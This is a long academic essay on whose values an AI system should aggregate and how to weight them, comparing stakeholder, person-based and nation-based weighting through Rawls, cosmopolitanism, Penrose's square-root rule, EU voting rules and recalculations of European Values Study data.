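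The main weakness of this approach is that stakes are hard to measure. People have a reason to exaggerate their own, and whoever estimates stakes for them holds much of the power, so the boundary problem returns in another form. An opponent of assisted dying may sincerely feel that every such death is a catastrophe for her, and it's hard to say whether that is a stake or only an opinion. Defenders can reply that rough categories are enough, since patients plainly have more at stake in a medical chatbot than taxpayers who never fall ill.

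Small stakes also add up. If 5 million patients have a stake of 1 each and the other 8 billion people on Earth have a stake of 0.001 each, the outsiders' stakes total 8 million and they can outvote the patients. To prevent this, a designer has to round small stakes down to zero, which still draws a boundary between people who count and people who don't.

Even so, giving people influence in proportion to their stakes works better than the alternatives for both the medical chatbot and the general model. Patients would have the most influence over the medical chatbot, and foreigners would have some influence over how it handles antibiotics. Everyone would have some influence over the general model, and people whose jobs or benefits depend on it would have more. The principle would also give a gay couple more influence than a distant opponent over how an assistant treats gay parents, a difference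 that the distance rule in the European study does not account for.

### Children, future people and animals

None of these arguments clearly applies only to living adults. A fourteen-year-old who asks the medical chatbot about contraception is subject to its rules and has a large stake in them. The usual reason for denying children the vote is that they lack judgement, but this is less persuasive for a survey of values, where each answer has a tiny effect and nobody has to choose a government. Researchers can ask teenagers directly, but someone else would have to answer for small children, and parents may want something different from what the child will want later.

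Future people may have more at stake than anyone else if today's AI systems fix values for a long time, but nobody can ask them what they value. They could outnumber the living many times over, so giving them equal weight would make the result depend almost entirely on guesses about their values. Their values will also depend partly on the AI systems they grow up with, so a system built on a guess could help make that guess true. Keeping today's choices reversible seems a better way to serve future people than guessing their values.

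Goodin's argument supports counting animals because it rests on interests, and a hen has an interest in how a model answers a farmer's question about cage sizes. Abizadeh's rests on autonomy, which hens presumably lack. Hens also have no value system of the kind that Lera-Leri and colleagues aggregate. But designers can protect hens and infants without giving them a say, for instance through a fixed rule against cruelty.

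### Starting from all of humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should base its actions on the wishes of the whole human species. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those wishes agree.

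Yudkowsky would include everyone, partly because he thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. His strategic reason is that if the first superintelligence served only its makers, everyone else would have a motive to fight over who builds it. The starting population could later expand under his scheme, because people's improved wishes could include bringing in others.

Nick Bostrom presents the argument about conflict sympathetically in *Superintelligence* (2014), but he also shows that "all of humanity" leaves unclear whether to count embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, or people not yet born, and whether to include animals and digital minds. He considers starting with living adults and relying on their improved wishes to protect everyone else.

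Critics doubt that humans can be trusted to extend consideration to other beings. Seth Baum's point that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out" applies here, because the people counted at the start decide whether to count others. Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023) argues that starting from humans alone leaves animals and possible digital minds dependent on human goodwill. If improved human wishes still ignored them, they could suffer on an enormous scale. Moret would include all sentient beings from the start.

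A defender of counting only humans can answer that nobody knows what it means to extrapolate a hen's wishes, and that well-informed humans would care about her if she matters. The first point is strong, but the second would leave the hen relying on humans, much as women in the United States had to rely on men to give them the vote.

A more basic problem for existing systems is that nobody knows how to extrapolate people's values. Surveys only record the values people have now. The argument about conflict still applies, though, because if a model used worldwide relies on a consensus that leaves out whole countries, those countries have a reason to build a rival. For such a model, all living people seem the right default, and anyone who wants to exclude somebody should have to explain why.

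### Adding and removing countries

In the European data, the result can depend heavily on which countries are included. With population weights and p = 1, Lera-Leri and colleagues published a preference for religiosity of 0.444, so permissiveness wins. The following table repeats the calculation with different lists of countries. Apart from the published row, its figures are new calculations based on the paper's country scores and approximate populations for 2020.

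| Who counts | p = 1 (median) | p = 2 (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 countries, as published in 2022 | 0.444 | – |
| 34 countries, recalculated | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| The 20 EU members among them | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Russia removed | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Turkey added | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Latvia and Ukraine added | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Turkey added, Russia removed | 0.40 | 0.54 |

To find the median, one ranks the countries from least to most religious and adds up their populations until reaching half of the total. The 34 countries have about 687 million inhabitants, half of which is about 343 million. The countries up to Austria (0.44) have about 340 million, and Hungary (0.46) takes the total past half. The median is therefore 0.46 instead of the published 0.444. An error of about 7 million in the populations, or 1% of the total, would explain the gap.

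Without Russia, the halfway point falls to about 270 million people, which is among the British, who score 0.38. Russia is almost evenly split, at 0.51, but removing it takes 146 million people off the religious side.

Turkey wasn't in this wave of the European survey. In the World Values Survey (2024) data for Turkey, collected in 2018, 60% of respondents say religion is very important in their lives and 28.4% say it is rather important, a total of 88%. Adding Turkey's 84 million people moves the halfway point to about 385 million, which falls among the Russians, and religiosity wins. At p = 1, a Turkish share of 52% would have had the same effect.

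The verdict may reverse even without Turkey. The European Values Study's *Final release of the EVS 2017 Integrated Datasets* added Latvia and Ukraine, bringing the number of countries to 36. The World Values Survey has a separate Ukrainian sample from 2020, in which 62% find religion important. With both countries included, the median is again 0.51, and Latvia is too small to change this, whatever share of its people find religion important. The result is provisional because the halfway point is only about 12 million people past the line between Lithuania and Russia, and the recalculation doesn't exactly reproduce the published starting point. The Turkish and Ukrainian percentages also come from raw counts of respondents, which, according to the survey catalogue, should not be treated as statistics for the population.

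In the last row, the median falls on the permissive side and the mean on the religious side, so the choice of members and the choice of p can't be made separately. That row is plausible, since the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, has Turkey as a member and expelled Russia in 2022.

When each country was given equal weight, the p = 1 result for the original 34 countries was a tie. Dropping Russia would change the result to permissiveness, at 0.48, and adding Turkey would change it to religiosity, at 0.51.

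### Members whom nobody asks

A gap in coverage occurs when researchers lack answers from people who are supposed to count. Ukrainians were missing for this reason, not because anyone decided to exclude them. Their data came out as a separate file in May 2021, and Latvia did its fieldwork that year. Leaving out Russians because one doesn't want their values in the result would be a decision about membership. One can tell the two apart by asking whether the designers would include the missing people if their data were readily available.

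In practice, gaps in survey data can easily exclude people. Greece took part in the 2017 wave of the European Values Study, but the study published the Greek data separately because of how the sample was drawn, so the main file has no Greek respondents. The gaps are much larger worldwide. The World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* combines 156,658 respondents from 92 countries and territories, so a developer who wants to count all living people would have no answers from roughly half of the world's countries.

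Some people in the sample don't answer every question. Of the 1,289 Ukrainians in the World Values Survey, 89 gave no answer on religion or didn't know. Ukraine's religious share is 62% if the analyst counts them as not religious and 66.5% if the analyst drops them. Dropping them makes no difference at p = 1, but at p = 2 it lifts the consensus for the 36 countries from 0.497 to almost exactly 0.500, the line between the two values. People who refuse the whole interview, or who live in prisons and care homes that household surveys tend to miss, don't appear in the data at all. Statisticians can give extra weight to respondents of the same age and education as the missing people, but they have to assume that the missing people think like those respondents.

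The survey includes only adults but weights each country by its total population, so adults gain influence from their country's children. This effect can be large. Suppose two countries have 10 million adults each, but one has 5 million children and the other has 2 million. Their weights are 15 million and 12 million, so each adult in the first country has 25% more influence. In effect, all the adults in a country cast its children's votes, whether or not they are parents. Weighting by adult population would end this but leave children with no influence. Surveying older children would be better than either method of weighting.

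## One vote per person or one vote per nation: the moral arguments

Even if everyone agreed that all living people should count, designers would still have to choose between weighting every person equally and weighting every nation equally. India has about 1.477 billion inhabitants in 2026, according to Worldometer's *most populous countries*. Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, has 9,362, according to the UN projection cited in StatisticsTimes' *Population of Tuvalu* (2026). If the two countries get equal weight, each Tuvaluan's values count about 158,000 times as much as each Indian's.

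If every person has the same weight instead, Tuvalu has almost no influence. INED's *All countries* lists a UN projection of 8.3 billion people for the world, so Tuvaluans hold about 1/887,000 of the total weight. If every Tuvaluan switched from one end of a 0-to-1 scale to the other, the world average would move by about 0.000001.

### Sovereignty, self-determination and small cultures

Equal weight for nations has a legal model. Under Article 2 of the Charter of the United Nations, the organisation rests on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", and each member has one vote in the General Assembly. An argument from sovereign equality to equal national weighting could run as follows:

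1. No state has authority over another, whatever its size.
2. States should therefore settle shared matters as equals.
3. The values of an AI system that people use in every country are a shared matter.
4. So every state's values should have the same weight.

The argument for one vote per nation is weak where it moves from treating nations "as equals" to giving them "the same weight". Sovereignty protects a small state mainly by letting it refuse. Tuvalu, for example, need not sign a treaty it dislikes. Equal weighting would give Tuvalu one vote among 193 UN members and no right to refuse, so the others could override it on every question. The UN itself treats its members as legal equals but gives five of them a permanent veto in the Security Council.

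Self-determination is a separate idea, named in Article 1 of the United Nations Charter, which refers to the "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". It roughly means that a people may run its common life in its own way. An AI system that tutors a country's children according to foreign values arguably limits that freedom. But giving every country equal weight is a poor remedy, because a complete reversal of opinion in one of 193 countries would move the average by only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. A people with a right to govern itself has a better claim to a system that follows its own values than to a small influence on one shared by all countries.

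The argument from small cultures is stronger because the harm is easier to see. By Worldometer's figures, India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together have 51% of the world's people. If every person counts equally, a view held by most people in each of these countries will weigh heavily on any question, including one about a custom that exists only on a few islands. Weighting nations equally cuts the seven countries' combined share to 3.6%.

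Giving each nation one vote protects only cultures that have a state. The Navajo Nation in the United States has about 400,000 enrolled members, more than forty times the population of Tuvalu, and would have no vote of its own.

### Rawls's agreement between peoples

The most developed philosophical case for treating nations as equals is in John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999). Rawls had earlier used a thought experiment, the original position, to find fair rules for a single society. In it, representatives of the citizens negotiate without knowing whom they represent, so nobody can tilt the rules in their own favour. *The Law of Peoples* repeats the experiment for international relations, with representatives who speak for whole peoples and don't know the size of their people's territory or population.

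Rawls defines a liberal people as one with a reasonably just democratic government, citizens united by "common sympathies", and a willingness to deal fairly with others. He argues that representatives of such peoples would insist on equality between peoples. They would also reject utilitarianism, because no people would agree, as a first principle, that benefits to another people can outweigh hardships to itself.

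The same reasoning can be applied to weights. A representative who does not know whether they speak for 9,000 people or 1.4 billion would be reckless to accept a rule that gives small peoples almost no influence, so equal national weighting looks like the safe choice.

But the answer depends on whom the representatives stand for. Suppose they stood for individuals who didn't know their nationality. Each individual would have a better than even chance of belonging to one of the seven largest countries, and about one chance in 887,000 of being Tuvaluan. The representatives would then have little reason to give a Tuvaluan 158,000 times the weight of an Indian. In *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge points out that each citizen has a representative in the version for a single society, which is supposed to model the equality of all persons, while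 only peoples have one in the international version.

*Rawls's framework for global justice* (2011) finds two reasons in Rawls's writing for starting from peoples: one has to start somewhere, and peoples already exist as actors in the world. Neither seems enough to justify such a large difference in influence between individuals.

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls gives a better reason for starting from peoples rather than individuals. He thinks starting from individuals with equal liberal rights amounts to assuming that only liberal societies are acceptable, when some non-liberal societies may deserve respect too. This is a serious objection to imposing liberal institutions abroad, but it gives little reason to weight survey data by nation. Researchers who compute a national average already count each respondent as an individual, so they can't easily object to doing the same across borders.

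Rawls's equality between peoples also does not mean equal weight in everything. He expects larger peoples to contribute more to shared organisations and to receive proportionately more from them, and he allows inequalities even in an ideal United Nations. His objection to utilitarianism is a problem for any weighted average, since an average lets a close match with one country's values make up for a poor match with another's. He never proposed pooling the values of peoples, and his argument supports letting each people keep its own values at least as much as it supports pooling them.

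### Equal concern for every person

Beitz (1999) distinguishes a liberalism that takes the nation-state as basic from a cosmopolitan liberalism in which each individual's interests deserve equal concern. Pogge defends the cosmopolitan view in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992) and identifies three core ideas: individual human beings are the ultimate units of moral concern, every living human has that status equally, and everyone must recognise that status. Pogge writes that nations matter "only indirectly", because of their members.

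Supporters of equal weights per person also point out that nobody chooses where to be born, and that many of today's borders result from wars, dynastic marriages and the decisions of colonial administrators. *Cosmopolitan Impartiality and Patriotic Partiality* (2005) quotes the political theorist Simon Caney's view that people's entitlements should not depend on "factors such as their nationality or citizenship". If influence over an AI system is such an entitlement, a Tuvaluan and an Indian should have the same amount.

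Rawls answers that dwelling on the arbitrariness of borders is a mistake. Without a world state there must be some borders, and they serve a purpose, because land deteriorates unless somebody is responsible for it. This may justify using borders to decide who should look after Tuvalu's coastline, but it doesn't justify using them to weight opinions, so that a Tuvaluan's opinion of divorce counts more than an Indian's.

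The cosmopolitan argument also has a gap, because equal concern doesn't automatically mean equal votes. Mikalsen (2019) sees no necessary conflict between moral cosmopolitanism and a legal order of sovereign states. Pogge himself would spread political authority over territorial units of many sizes instead of concentrating it in one world government. A cosmopolitan could accept extra weight for small countries if this served individuals everywhere better than equal weight did. But she would need evidence that it does, while someone who treats nations as the basic unit of moral concern would not.

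### People who care about their nation

Someone who defends equal weight for nations can accept that only persons matter in the end and still argue that persons care about their nations. Many people want their language and customs to survive, and would feel humiliated if a widely used AI system treated them as a curiosity. Cosmopolitans needn't condemn such loyalties. Pogge separates the justice of institutions from the ethics of personal conduct, so a cosmopolitan can demand that institutions treat everyone equally without having to be impartial in her own life.

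If attachment to a nation is what gives it weight, the attachments of 1.4 billion Indians should add up to far more than those of 9,362 Tuvaluans. But Tuvaluans stand to lose more. An AI system that leaves out Indian customs will annoy people, but they can learn those customs in plenty of other places. If schools in Tuvalu come to rely on a system that has no information about Tuvaluan customs, the customs may disappear. This supports extra protection on questions where a culture is at risk, which is a much narrower claim than equal weight for every nation on every question.

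Weighting persons equally can also produce permanent minorities, groups that lose again and again. Majority rule is easiest to accept when the losers of one vote can hope to win the next. In the earlier example of three countries with 80, 15 and 5 million inhabitants, suppose nearly everyone in the large country agrees on most questions, and nearly everyone in the two small countries disagrees with them. The 20 million people in the small countries would lose on all of those questions.

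If each nation had one vote, the two small countries would win every time instead, and 80 million people would be the permanent losers. The problem of permanent minorities is therefore a good reason to give the losing side some protection, whichever weighting a designer chooses, but it is not in itself a reason to give nations equal votes.

### Splitting and merging countries

Suppose three countries have equal weight, and the shares of their people who answer yes to some question are 70%, 40% and 30%. The average is 46.7%, so the answer is no. If the first country then splits into three states, each at 70%, the average over the five countries is 56% and the answer becomes yes, although nobody has changed their mind.

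Six of the 34 countries in the European study were once parts of Yugoslavia, which would have had a single vote. Together they have six votes for about 20 million people, while Germany has one vote for over 80 million.

Until the 1970s, Tuvalu and what is now Kiribati were a single British colony. Had they stayed together, they would share one vote, and each Tuvaluan would have roughly a fifteenth of the weight that one vote per nation now gives her. This looks like a clear case of a historical accident deciding how much a person counts.

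Yet the Tuvaluans separated after a referendum, and they differ from the people of Kiribati in language and culture. A defender of equal nations can say that they were always two peoples, and that giving their shared colony a single vote would have been the mistake. But that argument supports counting peoples, which is a different rule from counting states. The UN Charter contains both ideas, since it gives sovereign equality to member states and the right of self-determination to peoples. Counting states rewards countries that split, but if we count peoples instead, someone must decide whether the Kurds, Scots and Catalans each qualify.

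Researchers can change the number of votes by accident, which is a more realistic danger than a government breaking up its country to gain influence over a chatbot. The World Values Survey, for instance, lists Hong Kong and Macau separately from mainland China, so anyone who gives each entry in its data a weight of 1 gives China three votes.

Merging nations has the opposite effect. When East and West Germany united in 1990, two UN members became one. If each nation had one vote, East Germans' share would have fallen from a whole vote to about a fifth of one. Rawls discusses a possible union of Belgium and the Netherlands and requires only that the voters of each society agree to it. That requirement is sensible for a political union, but it would be odd if agreeing to share a parliament halved two countries' combined influence over AI systems.

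Weighting by population avoids this problem if the rule takes a mean of national figures, but not if it takes a median. Suppose two countries have 10 million inhabitants each and yes shares of 40% and 64%, and a third has 15 million and a share of 45%. The weighted median is 45%, so the result is no. If the first two merge, the new country has 20 million inhabitants and a yes share of 52%. It holds more than half of the total weight, so the median rises to 52% and the result becomes yes, although the share of all people who say yes is 49% both before and after the merger.

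### A persecuted minority in a small nation

A country of one million people might have an ethnic minority of 100,000. If the other 900,000 think that schools should ban the minority's language, and the minority disagrees, the country enters the calculation with a score of 0.9 in favour of the ban.

If the persecution then drives all 100,000 into exile, the country's score rises to 1.0. Under equal nations its weight stays the same, so expelling its dissenters increases its pull in favour of the ban. Under equal persons, the 900,000 supporters count for as much as before, and the refugees' opposition still counts as long as someone surveys them where they now live. This is one of the strongest arguments for equal persons.

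Giving each person one vote doesn't protect the minority, however. Its 100,000 members have almost no influence on a worldwide calculation, whether they stay or leave. If most people elsewhere have never heard of the language, the answer will depend on vague opinions about national unity. Minorities spread over several countries have the same problem. Europe's Roma number perhaps 10 million, several times the population of Slovenia, but they get no vote of their own if each nation has one, and they are outnumbered almost everywhere if each person has one.

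Rawls relies on rights rather than votes to limit a people's self-determination. A people that violates human rights or limits the rights of minorities is open to criticism and, in grave cases, intervention. His theory gives full equality only to peoples that respect human rights. Designers who cite Rawls in support of equal weights for nations would therefore have to exclude countries whose governments violate these rights, or fix certain rights so that the calculation can't override them. Excluding a country would also exclude its minorities, so fixed rights seem the better option.

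Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, objects that the populations of real states aren't "peoples" in Rawls's sense, and that the theory lacks principles for conflicts between groups within a state. A country where most citizens want to suppress a minority's language hardly has the common sympathies that are supposed to make it one people.

### Why a national average is not a people's voice

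Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, observes that Rawls tends to treat societies as moral agents with interests of their own and a capacity for responsibility. If nations were such agents, it would make sense to ask what a nation values, but a survey average still wouldn't be the answer. According to Rawls, the citizens of a liberal people and the associations they form have conceptions of a good life, but the people as a whole does not share one. He would probably see an average score for the importance of religion as a statistic about citizens, not a commitment of their nation.

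Peoples can act together, but only through a procedure. Ireland approved same-sex marriage in a 2015 referendum with 62% in favour, but a survey with the same result would not have decided the matter.

An average also hides how people disagree. Suppose people in two countries rate divorce on the European study's scale from −1 to 1. In one country, everyone is indifferent and answers 0. In the other, half answer −1 and half answer 1. Both countries enter the calculation as 0. An AI system that avoided taking sides on divorce might suit the first country well but disappoint everyone in the second.

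Taking the mean of national vote shares improves on bloc voting in one respect, because it reflects the size of each nation's majority. Suppose two nations favour a proposal by 51% to 49% and a third is 99% against it. With one vote per nation, the proposal passes two to one. The mean yes share is only 34%, so by that measure it fails. The median is 51%, so using the median would still pass it.

The mean still hides most of the disagreement. If country i has nᵢ inhabitants, an average score mᵢ and a variance vᵢ (the average squared distance of its inhabitants from mᵢ), then the total squared distance of all persons from a consensus x is

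Σ nᵢ(mᵢ − x)² + Σ nᵢvᵢ

A calculation based on national averages leaves out disagreement within countries. That disagreement is the same whatever consensus is chosen, so omitting it doesn't change which consensus is best, but it makes the consensus look far more popular than it is. If 60% of people say yes in one country and 40% in another of equal size, the consensus is 0.5. Each country's average is 0.1 away from it, so the average squared distance is 0.01, while the variance within the countries is 0.24. The national averages therefore capture 4% of the disagreement, and the other 96% is between people who live in the same country.

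Changing the weights doesn't help. If nations count equally, each term in the two sums has a weight of 1 instead of nᵢ, and the variance within each country still drops out.

Under either weighting, designers can keep a country's dissenters visible by entering each person's answer separately. To weight nations equally, they can give each person a weight of one divided by the country's population, so that the country's total weight is still 1.

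### What each weighting commits a designer to

People who would give every nation equal weight see the world as a society of self-governing nations with equal standing. They accept that a person's influence will then depend on her nationality. Others see humanity as a single public and would give each person equal weight, accepting that a small culture may be outvoted every time.

Rawls considers two societies that are both internally just, but the poorest people in one are worse off than the poorest in the other. Redistribution could help them without making either society unjust. Rawls is indifferent to this redistribution because both societies are already just. A cosmopolitan favors it because she cares how the worst-off individuals fare. Someone who agrees with Rawls here has a reason to aggregate values by nation, while someone who finds his indifference unacceptable will probably prefer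 to aggregate them by person.

Neither choice is a neutral default, although software can make one look like it. An unweighted average over a table of countries gives every nation the same weight. Pooling all the individual answers counts persons equally only if each country's sample is proportional to its population. The European Values Study didn't sample countries this way, so small countries are over-represented in its pooled data, and researchers have to correct for population to count persons equally.

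For a general-purpose model that talks to individuals about their own lives, the case for weighting persons equally seems stronger. The best arguments for weighting nations equally concern the survival of small cultures and the right of a people to govern itself, and an equal share in a worldwide average does little for either. A system that helps governments negotiate fishing quotas is different because the states are the parties, and each can leave the negotiation.

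## Weighting rules between equal nations and equal persons

Designers who dislike both extremes can choose a weighting rule in between. Beisbart and Hartmann (2010), in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules under interstate utility dependencies*, describe a whole family of such rules with one formula, in which a country with nᵢ inhabitants gets the weight

wᵢ ∝ nᵢ^α

With α = 0 all countries have equal weight, and with α = 1 weight is proportional to population. With α = 0.5 weight is proportional to the square root of population, so a country with 100 times as many people gets 10 times the weight.

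In the earlier example of three countries with 80, 15 and 5 million inhabitants, square-root weights give them 59%, 26% and 15% of the total. Each inhabitant of the smallest country then counts four times as much as an inhabitant of the largest, compared with sixteen times if nations are weighted equally. The weighted average share in favour of assisted dying is 50.4%, a narrow yes that becomes a no if α is below about 0.48.

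Sweden once proposed square-root weights for the European Union's Council of Ministers. According to Beisbart and Hartmann (2006), in *Welfarism and the assessment of social decision rules*, the French president Jacques Chirac responded by asking what the political significance of the square root was. The usual answer comes from probability theory.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, proposed the rule in 1946 for a union in which each country holds a majority vote and its delegate then casts the country's whole weight for the winning side. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters* (2025) explains that the rule gives every voter the same probability of deciding the outcome if people vote independently.

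Suppose a country has n voters, where n is odd, and each of them votes yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin. A voter decides the national result only if the other n − 1 voters split exactly in half. The probability of this is the number of ways they can split evenly, divided by the number of ways they can vote:

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n − 1) ≈ √(2/(πn))

With three voters, the other two disagree half the time, so the probability is 1/2. With five voters, it is 6/16. The approximation on the right comes from Stirling's formula for factorials and is already very close at 101 voters, where the probability is about 8%. The probability falls to about 1 in 1,250 for a million voters and 1 in 12,500 for 100 million. With 100 times as many voters, the number of yes votes is typically ten times as far from half the total, so an exact tie among the others is ten times less likely.

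A voter decides the union's result only if her vote decides her country's vote and her country's vote decides the result. Voters in every country have the same chance of doing this only if a country's chance of deciding the result grows with the square root of its number of voters.

Penrose's rule sets the weights in that proportion, but a member's influence may not match its weight. In the example, the largest of the three countries has 59% of the weight, so it decides every vote alone if each country votes as a bloc and a simple majority of the weight wins. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites a 1978 proof that, with seven or more voters, a member's power can rise when its weight falls.

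The more serious problem is the assumption that each voter is equally likely to vote yes or no. If each of a million voters instead has a 51% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie among the others drops from 1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 10^90. In reality, a population's leaning varies from question to question. If every leaning from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the chance that one voter is decisive is exactly 1/n. A country with 100 times as many voters then needs 100 times the influence, so the same ideal of equal influence leads to weights close to proportional to population.

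Many questions about values also have more than two answers. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) extended the analysis to positions on a scale and again arrived at a square root rule for voters with independent preferences. But Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016) found that when people in the same country tend to agree, a country's power should be proportional to its population. The square root rule therefore depends on the assumption that people in a country form their opinions independently, which a designer should check before using it.

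### Two compromises in the European Union

The European Parliament gives small countries more seats per inhabitant than large ones, without using a square root. Article 14 of the Treaty on European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016) allows at most 750 members plus the President, with 6 to 96 seats per country, and requires "degressively proportional" representation. The European Council (2023) defines this in its decision on the Parliament's composition. Before rounding, a country with more people must be entitled to more seats, and each of its members must represent more citizens than a member from a smaller country.

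Any α strictly between 0 and 1 meets these conditions, so they allow many different allocations. In the 2024–2029 European Parliament, Germany has 96 seats and Malta has 6. Their 2023 populations were about 84.4 million and 0.54 million, so a German member represents about 880,000 people and a Maltese member about 90,000. These two countries' seats correspond to an α of about 0.55, and those of Spain and Sweden to about 0.70. The seat numbers came from political negotiations, not a single formula, and the European Council has asked the Parliament to propose an objective method by the end of 2026.

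The Council, where member governments' ministers meet, uses a double majority instead. Under Article 16(4) of the same treaty, a proposal normally passes if at least 55% of the countries support it and those countries contain at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four countries, so three large ones cannot block a proposal alone. *On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) describes the same two thresholds in the draft European Constitution, which never came into force.

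In the three-country example, a proposal would need support from two of the three countries and from 65 million people. Neither the largest country alone nor the two small countries together could pass a proposal. This protects both sides better than any choice of α, because an average can always let one side outweigh the other.

Requiring a double majority would often produce deadlock. In the European data, religiosity leads in 17 of the 34 countries and permissiveness in the other 17, which have about 51% of the people, so neither value would win. When a proposed law fails, the old law stays in force, but an AI assistant asked about divorce has to give some answer. Its designers would need to choose a default for such cases, perhaps describing the disagreement without taking a side, and that default would apply to many of the most disputed questions.

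Choosing a threshold involves a judgement about how harmful unwanted change is. By Barberà and Jackson's calculation, a 65% threshold maximises expected welfare if an unwanted change hurts people about 1.86 times as much as a wanted change helps them. It's unclear what would count as "change" in an AI system that has no established values yet.

### Which weights maximise welfare?

Barberà and Jackson ask which weights maximize total welfare, leaving aside whether everyone has equal influence. They conclude that a country's vote should be weighted by its expected surplus, which is the number of people who agree with the country's vote minus the number who disagree, averaged over many questions. If a country votes yes and 62% of its people agree, the surplus on that question is 24% of its population.

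Their smallest example has three countries with one, one and three inhabitants, and each inhabitant is equally likely to favour either of two options. Under population weights, the third country decides alone. But its inhabitants are often split two to one, so its majority outnumbers its minority by only 1.5 people on average. The best weights are therefore 1, 1 and 1.5, which let any two countries outvote the other. If each person gains 1 from getting her way and loses 1 otherwise, the expected total is 1.75 with these weights and 1.5 with population weights.

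Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks of people to see how the weights change with population. People in the same block, such as farmers or union members, always agree with each other, while different blocks form their opinions independently. With N blocks of b people each, the average surplus is roughly b√(2N/π).

If blocks have the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and a country's weight grows with the square root of its population. With blocks of a million people, Germany has 83 blocks and a weight of 7.3, compared with a weight of 1 for a country with a single block. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks, and a country's weight is proportional to its population.

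The voting weights in the EU's Nice Treaty of 2000 closely fit the model with blocks of a million people. The model's weights explain 96% of the variation in the treaty's weights, while population explains 81%. Barberà and Jackson don't take this as evidence that the treaty was right. They suspect that small countries have more than one block but fewer than large ones, which would put the best weights between the model's weights and weights proportional to population.

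Maximising total welfare can also disadvantage small countries. Suppose two countries have one block each and a third has five. The weights that maximise total welfare let any two countries outvote the third. If the third country grows to seven blocks, its weight rises to 2.19, more than the other two combined, and they lose all influence.

Claus Beisbart and Luc Bovens examined this conflict between welfare and equality in 2007, and Beisbart and Hartmann restate their results. If citizens' interests are independent, square-root weights with a 50% threshold maximise average welfare and nearly equalise it between countries. If all citizens of a country have the same interests, the two goals conflict, because population weights maximise average welfare while equal weights equalise it.

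Most countries lie between these two cases, but in the model even a little agreement within countries is enough to favour population weights. Beisbart and Hartmann treat each person's interest in a proposal as the sum of a national tendency, with standard deviation s, and a personal component, with standard deviation t. The expected surplus is then proportional to

√(n²s² + nt²)

With s = 0, this is the square-root rule. If the national tendency is just one hundredth as large as the personal component, the ratio of the best weights for countries of 80 and 5 million people rises from 4 to almost 16, the ratio of their populations. This happens because the personal components mostly cancel out among millions of people, while the shared tendency remains.

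Europeans' opinions on religion are far from independent of one another. If every European had the same 53% chance of finding religion important, independently of everyone else, the national share in a country of one million people would typically differ from 53% by about 0.05 percentage points. A survey of 1,660 people would add an error of a little over one point. The actual shares range from 22% in Czechia to 94% in Georgia. One question isn't enough to establish how countries would divide over many others, but the scores for divorce and for homosexual parents also vary far more between countries than they would if opinions were independent.

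*The Mean Voter, the Median Voter* reports a similar pattern in simulations where voters hold positions on a scale. Weights based on the square root of population do best when voters' positions are independent, while weights proportional to population do better when differences between countries dominate.

The best α also depends on whether countries resemble each other. Beisbart and Hartmann simulated two million votes among the 27 EU members, giving all citizens of a country identical interests. When they added a tendency common to the whole union, the best α fell from 1 to 0.66, presumably because a small country's vote is then about as good a clue to what everyone wants as a large country's. When they split the union into east and west and gave the two halves opposing tendencies, the best α was 1 again, the highest value they tried.

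### A survey average already contains the margin

All these arguments for the square root concern delegates who vote yes or no. A delegate's yes doesn't reveal whether 51% or 99% of the country agrees, so Barberà and Jackson have to estimate the surplus from the size of the population and how alike its members are.

Researchers who compute a consensus from a survey know each country's margin. In the three-country example, the largest country has 20 million more people in favour than against, while the other two each have 3 million more against than in favour. The overall margin is 14 million in favour, and reducing the largest country's weight would only distort it.

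Under an average (p = 2), giving everyone equal influence also requires weights proportional to population. A person who changes her answer from no to yes raises her country's share of yes answers by 1/n, where n is its population, and raises the consensus by that amount times the country's share of the total weight. If weights were proportional to the square root of population, each Tuvaluan would still count about 400 times as much as each Indian.

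The median (p = 1) is less simple, because a person's answer matters only if her country is the median one. Her answer still moves that country's share by 1/n, whereas Penrose's voter had a 1/√n chance of changing the national result. For people to have equal influence, a country's chance of being the median must therefore grow in proportion to its population.

Someone who finds the moral arguments for small nations and for equal persons both partly convincing could reasonably choose square-root weights as a compromise. But Penrose's mathematics would then give no reason to prefer an exponent of 0.5 to any other between 0 and 1, such as 0.4 or 0.7.

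### The European data with square-root weights

The choice of α affects the results in the European data. The table gives new calculations of the preference for religiosity, using the country scores published by Lera-Leri and colleagues and approximate 2020 populations.

| Weights | p = 1 (median) | p = 2 (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal nations (α = 0) | tie, 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.534 |
| Square root (α = 0.5) | 0.46 | 0.509 |
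| α = 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.498 |
| Population (α = 1) | 0.46 | 0.490 |

With square-root weights, the median favours permissiveness and the mean favours religiosity. The median country is again Hungary. The 17 countries on the permissive side have about 52% of the total weight, so the median result is close. Adding Turkey would raise the median to 0.51 and reverse that result.

Square-root weights give a higher mean than population weights because they shift influence from the largest countries to many smaller and more religious ones in the Balkans and the Caucasus. Russia, Germany, Britain, France and Italy have 62% of the people but only 37% of the square-root weight. The mean crosses 0.5 at an α of roughly 0.7. This crossing point is uncertain because the published mean for population weights is 0.495, slightly above the recalculated 0.490.

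Weighting countries by the square root of their population also keeps part of the reward for splitting a country. With population measured in millions, the six countries that once belonged to Yugoslavia would have a weight of 4.6 as a single state. Separately, their weights add up to 10.5, which is more than Germany's 9.2.

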